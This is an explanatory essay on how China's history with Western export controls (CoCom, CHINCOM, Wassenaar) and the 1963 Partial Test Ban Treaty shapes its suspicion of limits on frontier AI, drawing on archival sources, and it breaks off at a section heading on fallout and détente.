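# How China's experience of export controls and arms control treaties shapes its view of AI restrictions

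## How technology restrictions work and when they favour the leaders

Technology denial means deliberately keeping a technology, or the means to make it, from a particular country. The People's Republic of China first faced this soon after its founding in 1949. During the Korean War, the United States and its allies placed China under even stricter trade controls than the Soviet Union. In later decades, China faced arms control treaties that other powers had drafted. It denounced several of them as great-power monopolies, then joined some of the bodies it had attacked. Many Chinese analysts now expect limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to preserve the lead of those already ahead. Qi (2026) gathered this view from several of them in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the state-run newspaper Global Times. The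 historical record may partly explain this view, though an analyst can distrust a rival's proposal without knowing any history.

### Treaties and supplier regimes

States restrict technology through two main instruments, which put an excluded country in quite different positions.

Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and it can give them unequal duties. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) set the same rule for every member, banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), by contrast, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons, so a country that joins without them formally accepts a lesser position.

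A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on lists of goods to control, without a binding treaty. The model was CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls on communist states from 1949 to 1994. Marks's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes it as resting on a gentlemen's understanding among allies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, is just as informal and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Under its *Basic Documents* (2015), members act through their own laws and at their own discretion. They meet in Vienna, supported by a small secretariat, and no court or inspectorate enforces the rules.

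For the restricted country, treaties and supplier regimes differ mainly in consent. Treaties restrict states that have agreed to them and had some chance to bargain over the terms, whereas supplier regimes mostly restrict outsiders that have not agreed. China could refuse to sign the NPT, and did so for more than two decades. It could not refuse CoCom, because CoCom's members were only deciding what they themselves would sell. That is also the best defence of supplier regimes, since governments have long considered themselves entitled to refuse sales of militarily useful goods.

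### How a licence request passes through the club

Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use goods, meaning goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Marks recounts how, in the 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg broke CoCom rules by selling advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union, which used them to build quieter submarines. Machines of the same general type cut parts for civilian aircraft and power stations, so a control list cannot sensibly ban all milling machines. Instead, it sets a technical threshold, such as a certain precision or the number of axes along which the tool can move at once. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2018) places machine tools under Category 2, "Materials Processing".

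Suppose a factory in a non-member country orders such a machine from an American maker. The maker compares the machine's specifications with the American control list, which incorporates the shared list. If the machine exceeds the list's limits, the maker applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, for a licence. According to the National Law Review, the application includes the item's control number, specifications, quantity and value, the identity and ownership of the buyer and any intermediary, and a statement of who will use the machine and for what. The maker attaches contracts, datasheets and brochures as supporting documents.

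BIS rules allow the Departments of Defense, Energy and State to review any application. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides, on average within 14 days of the deadline for their recommendations. A department that disagrees with the decision then has five days to appeal to a higher committee, according to BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*; otherwise the decision is final. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2025 that poor information-sharing and limited consultation were compromising the integrity of these reviews.

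So far the club has only supplied the list, but it also requires members to report the exports they refuse. If the machine is on the Sensitive List, a shorter annex to the main dual-use list, Washington must notify every other member of a refusal, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, and give the intended recipient, the stated use and the reason. Members report refusals of ordinary listed items in bulk twice a year.

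The factory can still try to buy from a maker in a second member state. That state's government knows about the American refusal but may still approve the sale, because the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves the decision as its "sole responsibility". If it approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years, it has to tell the other members, again within 30 to 60 days. Members treat these messages as confidential diplomatic communications, so the factory's own government has no right to see them.

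CoCom required unanimity for exports to communist states, so any member could veto another's sale. Marks notes that the United States used the veto most. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Wassenaar does not even have a "no undercut" rule, which would bar members from selling what another member has refused to sell. American regulations still provide for review by other governments where a regime requires it, according to BIS, but Wassenaar does not require it.

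The same control list can produce a near-embargo or fairly open trade, depending on how governments use their discretion and how much information they share. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported that political tensions were harming the regimes' work in 2019, especially the sharing of intelligence about attempts to obtain controlled goods.

### Legal, material and procedural entrenchment

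An incumbent is a state or company that already holds a technology when a restriction on it is agreed. A rule entrenches incumbents if it preserves their lead, in law or in practice, whatever its drafters intended. A rule sincerely meant to prevent a war can entrench the leaders, and one designed to hold back a rival can fail completely.

Legal entrenchment means the rule gives incumbents rights that others lack, and the NPT is the clearest example. Drafters often create it by grandfathering, which exempts what already exists, or was already agreed, from a new rule.

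Material entrenchment means that a rule slows latecomers, whatever its wording. CoCom openly tried to do this by keeping machines out of communist factories. A rule that applies equally to all states can have the same effect. For example, a ban on nuclear tests hinders a state that is about to start testing far more than one that has finished.

Procedural entrenchment means that incumbents write and amend the rules. According to a Wassenaar Arrangement presentation, specialists from member states handle the Arrangement's control lists in its Experts Group, and the plenary of all members takes the overall decisions. Every decision needs consensus, including the admission of new members, so any one member can keep an applicant out. When members consider an application, they look at whether the state has already used the lists as a reference for its own controls, so an applicant may spend years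 following lists it had no part in writing.

A rule can give the leaders a material, legal or procedural advantage without giving them the others. The test ban preserves their material lead even though it binds every member equally. The NPT gives its members unequal legal rights, but this doesn't slow down a country that never wanted a bomb. The countries that write a control list gain procedural power, but that power has little material effect if an excluded country can make the listed goods itself or buy them from a non-member.

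Wassenaar also shows how national rules can introduce inequality that is absent from the founding text. By its own terms, the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. But an American guide for exporters, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, explains that the United States removed the most sensitive items from several exceptions that let exporters ship without a licence, while keeping limited exceptions for certain exports to the European Union, Japan and Canada. Chinese and Japanese importers could therefore face different treatment for items on the same shared list.

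A rule that entrenches the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers may still make most other states safer, because states without the bomb also gain when their neighbours do not have one. In the 1960s President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), only ten have ever built or acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. How much of that restraint the treaties produced is debatable.

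### What to ask of each episode

A useful first step in comparing cases as different as a trade embargo and a test ban is to identify which states imposed the restrictions and what they withheld. "The West" is usually too broad a description, since the allies often disagreed about China and some of them wanted to trade with it.

The complaint of a double standard accurately describes a rule that did not bind the countries leading in the technology. If the rule did bind them, the complaint has to be that it burdened other countries more, which is harder to establish and depends on how far each side had developed the technology.

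An account of Chinese policy should cover both what China said and what it did, because the two often differed. A government may attack a treaty in public but observe most of it, or join a treaty it still believes is unfair. China's policy changed far more than its speeches alone would suggest.

Finally, whether the leaders kept their advantage does not show how much the restriction helped them. Leaders with more money and engineers might have stayed ahead without it, and those who lost their lead might otherwise have lost it sooner. A restriction can also slow its target at first but strengthen it later by pushing it to build its own industry, so its measured effect depends largely on the date chosen.

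### Strategic memory

Strategic memory means past events as a country's officials and analysts retell them to interpret present ones. These retellings are seldom complete and can omit whatever does not fit. For example, someone can invoke the embargo of the 1950s without mentioning that the United States considerably loosened its controls on China in the 1980s.

Evidence of strategic memory comes from several kinds of text. Official statements are dated and give the government's position, but they are written to persuade. Memoirs by diplomats and weapons scientists can reveal what participants said to one another, though they were usually written decades later, when the outcome was known. Scholarship explains the reasoning most fully, but a professor in Beijing does not necessarily speak for the Foreign Ministry. School textbooks contain the lessons the state wants every pupil to learn, but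 they are not proof that an official had those lessons in mind when drafting a negotiating position twenty years later.

Much of the available testimony is less detailed than any of these sources. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a commentary whose author takes part in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, reports that some Chinese observers see "a broader historical pattern" in which the United States, once it has a strategic technology, tries to stop others from getting it or at least to slow them down. Because the commentary does not name the observers or tie the pattern to particular episodes, it is weak evidence about where the idea came from, though decent evidence that the idea circulates.

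It is also hard to tell whether a historical reference is the cause of a belief or only a justification for it, and better sources would only partly help. For example, an official who opposes a treaty because it would be expensive might mention an old embargo in a speech against it, even though the embargo is not the reason for the opposition.

A historical memory is more likely to be a cause of a government's position than a justification for it if it appears in private discussion, where there is no foreign audience to impress. The same is true if it shapes the details of what the government asks for, such as a place in the talks where the rules are drafted. It looks more like a justification if speakers drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient, or if people who never mention the history reach the same conclusion from present interests. Most Chinese government records of recent decades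 are closed to outsiders, so both readings will often fit the available evidence.

### Timeline, 1949 to 2026

CoCom was still operating while states created most of the nuclear bodies and treaties in Vermeer's chronology, from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to the second test ban treaty in 1996. China was at different times a target of these arrangements, a critic outside them and a member, and in some years it was all three.

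| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1949 | Mao Zedong proclaims the People's Republic of China; Western states set up CoCom |
| 1950 | China enters the Korean War; the United States embargoes trade with China |
| 1952 | The United States and its allies create CHINCOM, a committee for controls on China; it enforces the "China differential", the extra goods withheld from China but sold to the Soviet bloc |
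| 1957 | CHINCOM merges into CoCom; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begins work, inspecting civilian nuclear programmes and promoting peaceful uses |
| 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the PTBT; China denounces it |
| 1964 | China explodes its first nuclear device |
| 1968 | The NPT opens for signature; China stays out |
| 1974 | Exporting states begin the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the supplier regime for nuclear goods |
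| 1987 | Seven Western and allied governments found the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a supplier regime for missiles and drones |
| 1989 | The United States and European governments impose sanctions after the Tiananmen Square killings |
| 1992 | China joins the NPT |
| 1993 | The United States accuses the Chinese ship Yinhe of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients; a search finds none |
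| 1994 | CoCom ends |
| 1996 | The Wassenaar Arrangement starts with 33 members, including Russia but not China; China signs the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions and is not yet in force |
| 2004 | China joins the NSG; the MTCR does not admit it |
| 2008 | The NSG exempts India from its main condition for nuclear trade |
| 2018 | A US order cuts off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American components |
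| 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| 2026 | Chinese officials and analysts criticise American calls to slow frontier AI |

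## The 1950s embargo and CoCom's harsher list for China

CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey had joined by 1953, bringing the total to fifteen.

*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom's three lists. One covered munitions and another covered nuclear materials, and members seldom argued about either. The third covered dual-use goods, which CoCom divided according to how strictly it controlled them. Members embargoed the goods on International List I. They sold those on List II only up to a quota, and those on List III on condition that they kept track of the final use and reported the sale. A firm that wanted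 to sell an embargoed item needed its government to request an exception, which any other member could veto.

The lists depended on a loose idea of what counted as strategic. The Foreign Operations Administration's *East-West Trade Trends*, a 1954 report to Congress, defined strategic goods as those that would contribute significantly to the Soviet bloc's "warmaking power". It conceded that two equally competent experts might disagree about an item.

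CoCom could not punish a member that sold restricted goods, but the United States had the legal power to do so. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for ending American aid to any country that shipped such goods to the communist bloc, unless the president decided that stopping the aid would harm American security. The threat was potentially serious because American aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion in 1949, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. But no president ever cut off aid under the Act. When CoCom approved an exception, the president could cite that approval as a reason to continue aid. The 1979 chapter leaves open whether aid continued because the threat deterred sales or because Washington preferred to avoid a quarrel with its allies.

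### From the first controls to a separate China committee

The United States began controlling exports to China before the Korean War. Huang, in *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s*, dates the first list to early 1949, when Communist armies were marching towards the Yangtze. Washington refused all licences for goods with direct military uses. It licensed machinery with several uses only after confirming that the buyer was civilian, and did not restrict other trade. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* describes this policy as cautious.

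On 29 June 1950, days after the Korean War began, the State Department told two oil companies to stop shipping petroleum to China. On 20 July the Commerce Department revoked the export licences for multi-purpose machinery. The United States had therefore begun to cut off trade before Chinese troops entered the war in October, but the total embargo came afterwards. From 3 December every export to mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao needed a licence, and licences for China were practically unobtainable. On 16 December Washington froze Chinese assets and banned imports, and China seized American assets in return.

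In May 1951 the UN General Assembly, led by the United States, recommended that all members embargo shipments of military materials to China. This was much narrower than the American embargo, and Britain and other allies continued to sell China ordinary goods. The British argued that Hong Kong, which depended on the mainland for food and water, could not survive a complete break.

In 1952, under American pressure, the allies approved a second, much longer control list for China and set up CHINCOM to administer it. According to policy papers published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Japan accepted even stricter controls in a separate agreement with the United States, which later planned to release Japan from them gradually.

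### What the Soviet Union could buy and China could not

The China differential had two parts. CHINCOM members embargoed sales to China of goods on Lists II and III, which Soviet buyers could get in limited quantities or under surveillance. They also embargoed sales to China of a further set of goods, the China Special List.

The CIA's undated review, *Part B Individual Items on CHINCOM Differential Trade Control Lists*, identified some forty items that were important to China and costly or difficult to obtain by other routes. It named about a hundred more that mattered least, so the whole differential must have covered at least 140 items. Most were ordinary equipment for an industrialising country, such as machine tools, generators, turbines, ships, trucks and chemicals. The Soviet Union could buy crude oil, railway rails and zinc that China could not. CHINCOM members even withheld tungsten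 and antimony, although China was one of the world's main producers of both. Japan wanted to remove many of the items, including zinc, railway rolling stock and industrial water-treatment equipment.

The Korean armistice of July 1953 removed the original reason for treating China more harshly, and the Eisenhower administration was divided over whether to continue. Huang reports that President Eisenhower thought an embargo would make China more dependent on Moscow, while trade might draw it away. Most of his cabinet thought a poorer China would become a burden on the Soviet Union and the two would fall out. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles also wanted the differential to give China a "sense of ostracism", of being "not morally the equal of other countries", which he considered the greatest pressure available.

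In a paper for the National Security Council, also published by the Office of the Historian, the State and Defense Departments found no compelling economic argument for or against relaxing America's own embargo. They wanted to keep it for its political impact, which helped hold the allied controls in place.

### Soviet supply and the cost of the controls

China could get most of the listed goods through the Soviet bloc. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Differential International Trade Controls on Communist China* (1955) concluded that the extra controls on China did not deny it anything that the West would sell to Moscow. In 1954 more than 100,000 tons of controlled Western goods reached China through ports in communist Europe. They included over a quarter of China's iron and steel imports, which came through Poland.

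The detour cost money, mainly because Western ships could not carry listed goods to China even if the goods came from the Soviet Union. Soviet crude oil therefore travelled by rail instead of by Western tanker. The CIA estimated that China paid an extra $37 million to $43 million in 1955, of which $29 million to $35 million was for transport and $8 million was for higher prices from some suppliers. The Soviet Union and its European allies paid another $53 million to $76 million in freight, which gives some support to the cabinet's theory that the controls would burden Moscow.

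Eleven months earlier, the CIA's *Controls on Trade with Communist China* (1955) had given a much larger figure, about $200 million a year. That estimate covered all the non-communist world's controls, including the American embargo, which deprived China of a large export market and of money sent home by Chinese people in the United States. The sum would have let China increase its imports of badly needed capital goods by 50 percent. Even so, the agency judged that the controls had not significantly hindered China in obtaining essential goods.

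These estimates come from one side's intelligence service and mostly cover the cost of goods that China did eventually get. The agency acknowledged that delays had hurt production in some high-priority cases. It thought the effect was minor but could not estimate it. The cost of the differential also excludes the most advanced equipment on List I, which neither China nor the Soviet Union could legally buy without an exception.

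Soviet help also went well beyond forwarding Western goods. NATO's *Sino-Soviet Economic Relations* (1958), a note by the French delegation, cites a statement by China's finance minister that Soviet credits had reached 5,294 million yuan, or about $2.1 billion, by 1957. If the controls cost China $200 million a year from 1950 to 1957, the total loss was $1.6 billion, less than the credits. The comparison is rough because the credits included military aid and China had to repay them.

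### Britain abandons the differential

The allies had never been enthusiastic about the harsher list for China. Britain, Japan, France and West Germany pressed hardest for change, mostly for commercial reasons. They also objected on principle to treating China differently from the Soviet Union, as did Norway, Denmark and Portugal.

By 1956, member countries were getting around the list through a CHINCOM procedure that let them sell certain listed goods and notify the other members afterwards. According to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957), members used it so freely in the second half of 1956 that exceptions for the year reached $79 million, and China's recorded imports of metals and machinery doubled to about $40 million.

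On 7 May 1957 France proposed phasing out the differential within six months to a year. The United States offered to free many items if the others would tighten controls on the rest. A small group of delegates then proposed a compromise, which the United States and most other members accepted, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal refused. On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would from then on use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. His critics in the debate complained only about the delay (Hansard, 1957). One MP said the talks had really lasted more than three years, and another welcomed a "belated if partial return to common sense". Lloyd expected most other members to follow, and CoCom dropped the differential that year.

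The CIA finished its 1957 estimate about two weeks after Lloyd's statement. It calculated that relaxing the controls would let China import between $35 million and $190 million more each year from the non-communist world. The range is wide because it adds up four separate changes:

| Change | Possible gain to China per year |
|---|---|
| Allies reduce their China controls to the Soviet level | $35 million |
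| Allies let their tankers carry refined petroleum to China | up to $30 million |
| The United States reduces its own controls to the Soviet level | $75 million |
| China drops its own restrictions on trade with Japan | up to $50 million |

China's recorded imports from non-communist countries were $408 million in 1956, so the lower figure would be an increase of about 9 percent and the higher one an increase of almost half. But only $65 million of the possible gain depended on the allies. Beijing controlled another $50 million, because it was withholding coal and iron ore from Japan to make Tokyo abandon the CHINCOM controls. The United States kept its total embargo until 1971. The CIA thought the embargo hurt China mainly by denying it a market for its exports, since China could buy virtually every American product somewhere else.

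### The Soviet withdrawal of 1960 and self-reliance

In July 1960, the Soviet government announced that it was recalling its experts from China, after several years of worsening quarrels with Mao Zedong over doctrine and the leadership of the communist world. More than a thousand engineers and scientists left within weeks. Factories stood half-built, and the atomic programme had to continue without Soviet help.

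The Chinese term for self-reliance, *zili gengsheng*, means roughly "regeneration through one's own efforts". Mao used it in the 1940s, when his forces were under a Nationalist blockade, so the doctrine predates both CoCom and the Soviet withdrawal. China did not follow it very closely in the 1950s. In January 1955 the CIA considered China committed to integrating its economy with the Soviet bloc's, and the embargo, if anything, encouraged this by making Moscow the easiest supplier.

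The Soviet withdrawal in 1960 undermined that policy. The embargo had shown that enemies would withhold technology, which a communist government at war probably expected. The withdrawal showed that an ally might do the same, at short notice and for political reasons. This made it a better example than the embargo for anyone arguing that China should make its essential machines itself.

In practice China also looked for new suppliers, which the end of the differential had made easier. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes a 1962 trade agreement with Japan and a 1965 contract with the French manufacturer Berliet for 1,035 trucks and licences to build them in China. In 1973 the government planned to spend $4.3 billion on foreign plants and machines. Later in the decade the Ministry of Foreign Trade rejected the idea that self-reliance conflicted with learning from foreign countries.

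### Looser controls in the 1970s and 1980s

CoCom discriminated against China once more in the late 1960s, when its members simplified the licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China, hoping to hinder Chinese nuclear tests. President Richard Nixon ended the total American embargo in April 1971, and in January 1972 CoCom's members agreed to abolish CHINCOM, which had survived as a working group. By March 1975 they had removed 41 of the 42 items from this second differential, leaving only computers.

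Computer sales could still take years. In 1975 the American company Control Data applied to export a Cyber 172, a powerful computer for analysing seismic data from offshore oil exploration, to China through its French subsidiary. That September the US government refused to let another American firm, Burroughs, sell China a B-7700, which it considered too sophisticated. Deng Xiaoping, then a vice premier, complained about the restrictions to President Gerald Ford in December. The Cyber had a better chance because its use was narrower, but China would not accept inspections. Control Data then offered to station a technician at the site for eighteen months, without giving the technician unrestricted access to the machine, and China agreed in principle. The United States approved the sale in October 1976, and the computer arrived in September 1979.

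By then the Carter administration was moving towards what officials called a "China tilt". After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, CoCom's members agreed to treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union, the reverse of their policy in the 1950s. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, they gave China access to more advanced technology from 1981 until the Tiananmen killings of June 1989. In 1982 Washington and Tokyo approved the sale of two large computers, one from IBM and one from Hitachi, that Gong considers advanced enough to help nuclear development.

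CoCom closed in 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet bloc, and its members negotiated a successor without China.

### Batong in Chinese memory

Chinese writers call CoCom *Batong*, short for the Paris Coordinating Committee. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, report that Chinese policy discussions tend to focus on CHINCOM, the committee that singled China out. They quote no particular Chinese writers, so their account is better evidence of which part of the history people in China remember than of what those people conclude from it.

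American archives support much of China's grievance. The allies applied a harsher standard to China than to the Soviet Union, a far stronger military power, and kept it for almost four years after the fighting in Korea stopped. Dulles's remarks show that humiliation was part of the purpose. The usual American explanation, that the embargo was a response to Chinese aggression in Korea, fits the total ban of December 1950 but not the restrictions of the previous summer.

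CoCom's harsher list for China lasted about five years in its original form. Several allies tried to get rid of it for much of that time, and most of the goods on it reached China anyway. For most of the 1980s, China had better access to Western technology than any Soviet ministry did. The archives give little support to the idea that a united West kept technology from China for 45 years.

Gong, a Chinese historian at Chongqing University, argues that competition to sell computers to China helped break down the Cold War economic division of East Asia. Another Chinese historian, Dai (2010), argues in *US Trade Liberalization Policy and China's "Reform and Opening"* that the equipment China imported after the United States and CoCom relaxed their controls helped lay the technical and material foundations for the economic reforms that began in 1978.

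## The 1963 test ban treaty

On 5 August 1963, while China was looking for new suppliers to replace the Soviet Union, the Soviet, American and British governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) in Moscow. It came into force on 10 October and has no end date. Members may not explode nuclear devices in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. According to the reference article *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, they may still test underground if no radioactive debris leaves their territory. The treaty does not limit how many nuclear weapons they make or deploy.

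The three governments had aimed to ban all tests. According to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, their talks opened in Geneva in 1958 and failed because the two sides could not agree on verification. Fallout reveals a test in the open air, but the seismographs of the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspection as spying. By mid-July 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks, the American negotiator W. Averell Harriman thought Khrushchev was ready to accept a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The dispute over inspection explains well enough why the treaty left out underground tests, though the omission also suited weapons laboratories on both sides.

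Although the ban applied equally to every member, the amendment clause gave each of the three "Original Parties" a veto over any change.

### Why the ban weighed more on a newcomer

By August 1963 the three signatories had set off more than 500 nuclear explosions between them. All three had already tested underground, the United States since 1957.

A first nuclear test is much easier in the open air. Scientists can put the device on a tower, film the fireball to measure its power and send aircraft through the cloud to collect debris, which shows how well the nuclear fuel burned. For an underground test, engineers must dig a deep shaft or tunnel and seal it so that no gas escapes. The instruments must transmit their readings in the instant before the blast destroys them. The right depth depends on the size of the explosion, and a country testing its first bomb has no earlier results to help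 predict that size. Very large hydrogen bombs need extremely deep shafts. A missile carrying a live warhead, or a bomb dropped from an aircraft, cannot be tested underground.

Still, a determined country could overcome these difficulties and delays. France moved its tests underground in 1961, less than two years after its first explosion. India joined the PTBT and exploded its first device underground in 1974. If China had signed in 1963, it could probably still have built a bomb, but later, at greater expense and with less confidence that the weapon would work on a missile.

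### From Mao's decision to the hydrogen bomb

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces China's nuclear weapons programme to the 1954–55 crisis over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Mao knew that China could not match American nuclear strength, but thought even a few weapons would raise its standing.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and technical data. In June 1959 it went back on the promise, saying in a letter that a delivery might upset the test ban talks in Geneva. So four years before the 1963 treaty, Chinese leaders already had reason to connect a test ban with the denial of technology. Chinese scientists gave their first bomb the code name 596, after the year and month of the letter. The Chinese government made the refusal public on 15 August 1963, ten days after the treaty was signed, and called it a gift from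 Khrushchev to President Eisenhower.

| Date | Step in the Chinese programme |
|---|---|
| January 1955 | Mao authorises a full-scale nuclear effort |
| 1958 | China sets up a weapons research institute and starts building a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou |
| June 1959 | The Soviet Union refuses to deliver the sample bomb |
| 1960 | Work begins on a plutonium reactor at Jiuquan and is under way on a test site at Lop Nur; Soviet experts leave China |
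| January 1964 | Lanzhou produces its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium |
| August 1964 | Workers at Jiuquan assemble the first device |
| 16 October 1964 | China explodes the device on a tower at Lop Nur |
| 14 May 1965 | Second test |
| October 1966 | A Chinese missile carries a live nuclear warhead to its target |
| 17 June 1967 | China tests a full-scale hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

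When the three powers signed the PTBT, China was fourteen months from its first test. It conducted its 1964, 1966 and 1967 tests in the atmosphere, and could not have conducted the last two in that form underground.

### The Chinese statements of 1963 and 1964

The Chinese government attacked the treaty on 31 July 1963, after the negotiators had initialled it but before the formal signing. Taiwan Review's *Agreement to Disagree* (1963) quoted the attack at length, although the magazine's Taipei editors called Beijing's position "haughty and irrational". Beijing accused the three powers of "attempting to consolidate their nuclear monopoly" and of restricting countries under nuclear threat. It argued that the treaty dealt with tests separately from weapons, and so made it legal for the three to keep producing, stockpiling and using nuclear weapons. It refused to take part in what it called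 a "dirty fraud".

Premier Zhou Enlai sent China's counter-proposal to every head of government two days later. In Zhou's *Letter to All Government Heads* (1963), all countries were to renounce nuclear weapons, destroy existing ones and close the laboratories and factories that made them. They would begin with four measures:

- dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons kept abroad
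- create nuclear-free zones in Asia and the Pacific, Central Europe, Africa and Latin America
- stop all trade in nuclear weapons and in the technical data for making them
- end all tests, including underground ones

A conference of all the world's heads of government would discuss the plan.

The proposal would have required far more of the United States than of China, which had no nuclear weapons or foreign bases to give up. The Asian and Pacific zone would have included the United States and the Soviet Union, and the text did not mention inspection. However, the fourth measure would have stopped China's own programme just short of a first test. Beijing risked little by offering this because Washington was almost certain to reject the rest.

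China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, so their ambassadors met in Warsaw. On 7 August the Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, repeated the charge of monopoly and objected to how the treaty had been made. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) records him asking how a few nuclear powers could take matters affecting human destiny into their own hands. He added that no major international question could be settled without China. The American ambassador, John Cabot, replied that disarmament was impossible without verification. He also told Washington that Wang had spoken more emotionally than he had for some time. Whatever the treaty's merits, China had been excluded from drafting it, and it had no seat at the United Nations then.

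China directed much of its anger at Moscow. According to the CIA's chronology of the quarrel, China used its July statement to accuse the Soviet government of betraying its own people and other socialist countries. Moscow called the statement "impudent". Later in August, Moscow warned that making two or three atom bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy, NZPA-Reuter reported in *'China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs'*.

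On the day of its first nuclear test, China again called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) correctly noted that the United States had conducted several dozen underground tests since the treaty. It justified the Chinese bomb as a way to break the nuclear monopoly and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. China promised never to use them first and proposed another world summit.

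But China now wanted a different first step from that summit. The first steps it proposed in 1963 had included an end to all tests. Now it asked the nuclear powers, and countries about to join them, to promise not to use their weapons. On testing, it said only that it understood the "good wishes" of those who wanted tests to stop. China had carried out one test and still had to develop a hydrogen bomb, so it now had an interest in further tests.

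China still demanded a wider conference. According to the *Record of Zhou Enlai's Discussion with British Minister* (1964), Zhou told Douglas Jay, the British trade minister, that both large and small states had a right to speak on the subject. He thought countries without the bomb had to take part if anyone was to restrain those that had it.

### What Kennedy hoped the treaty would do

Declassified American records support much of the Chinese charge. On 22 January 1963 President Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test ban talks was to "halt or delay the development of an atomic capability by the Chinese Communists". He thought a treaty that left China out would not mean much.

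Still, a treaty could be useful against China even if China did not sign it. Kennedy believed that the Soviet Union also wanted to use an agreement to put pressure on China. Harriman went further, writing to the president the day after the meeting that if Moscow and Washington agreed on a ban, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities.

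The Defense Department then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, how the United States might "persuade or compel" China to accept a ban. The document collection *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes their reply of 29 April, which covered options from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack. The chiefs preferred joint action with the Soviet Union but warned that no method guaranteed Chinese cooperation. Their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, considered open military force unrealistic, partly because China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it.

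Washington tried several times to interest Moscow in curbing China's nuclear program. In May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, proposed a private exchange about the Chinese bomb to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who declined. On 15 July, as the treaty talks began, Kennedy instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, saying that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained because countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. He also refused to isolate China while France, already a nuclear power, was rejecting the treaty too.

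Accounts differ on how seriously Kennedy meant any of this. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, recalled in 1964 that the president used to think aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) treats a similar remark by Foster as evidence that officials considered arranging an "accidental" bombing with Moscow. Bundy later dismissed such discussions as talk without serious intent, but Burr and Richelson show that they went beyond talk. On 31 July, the day of China's statement, a senior Pentagon official secretly asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb the Chinese facilities with conventional weapons. In September the CIA discussed commando raids with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could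 carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down.

In mid-August Peking Radio accused the United States and the Soviet Union of colluding to keep China from getting the bomb. The State Department dismissed this as propaganda, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. Each side's claim was partly right, because Washington had sought such an arrangement a month earlier and Moscow had turned it down.

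Support for the American plans weakened over the following year. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia and that China would probably remain cautious. A raid might miss some facilities and would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting China's test happen unless the United States and China were already fighting, and he agreed. Ten days later Bundy approached Dobrynin again and found that the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. After the test, the administration looked for ways to slow the programme through trade controls instead.

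### Fallout, cost and détente

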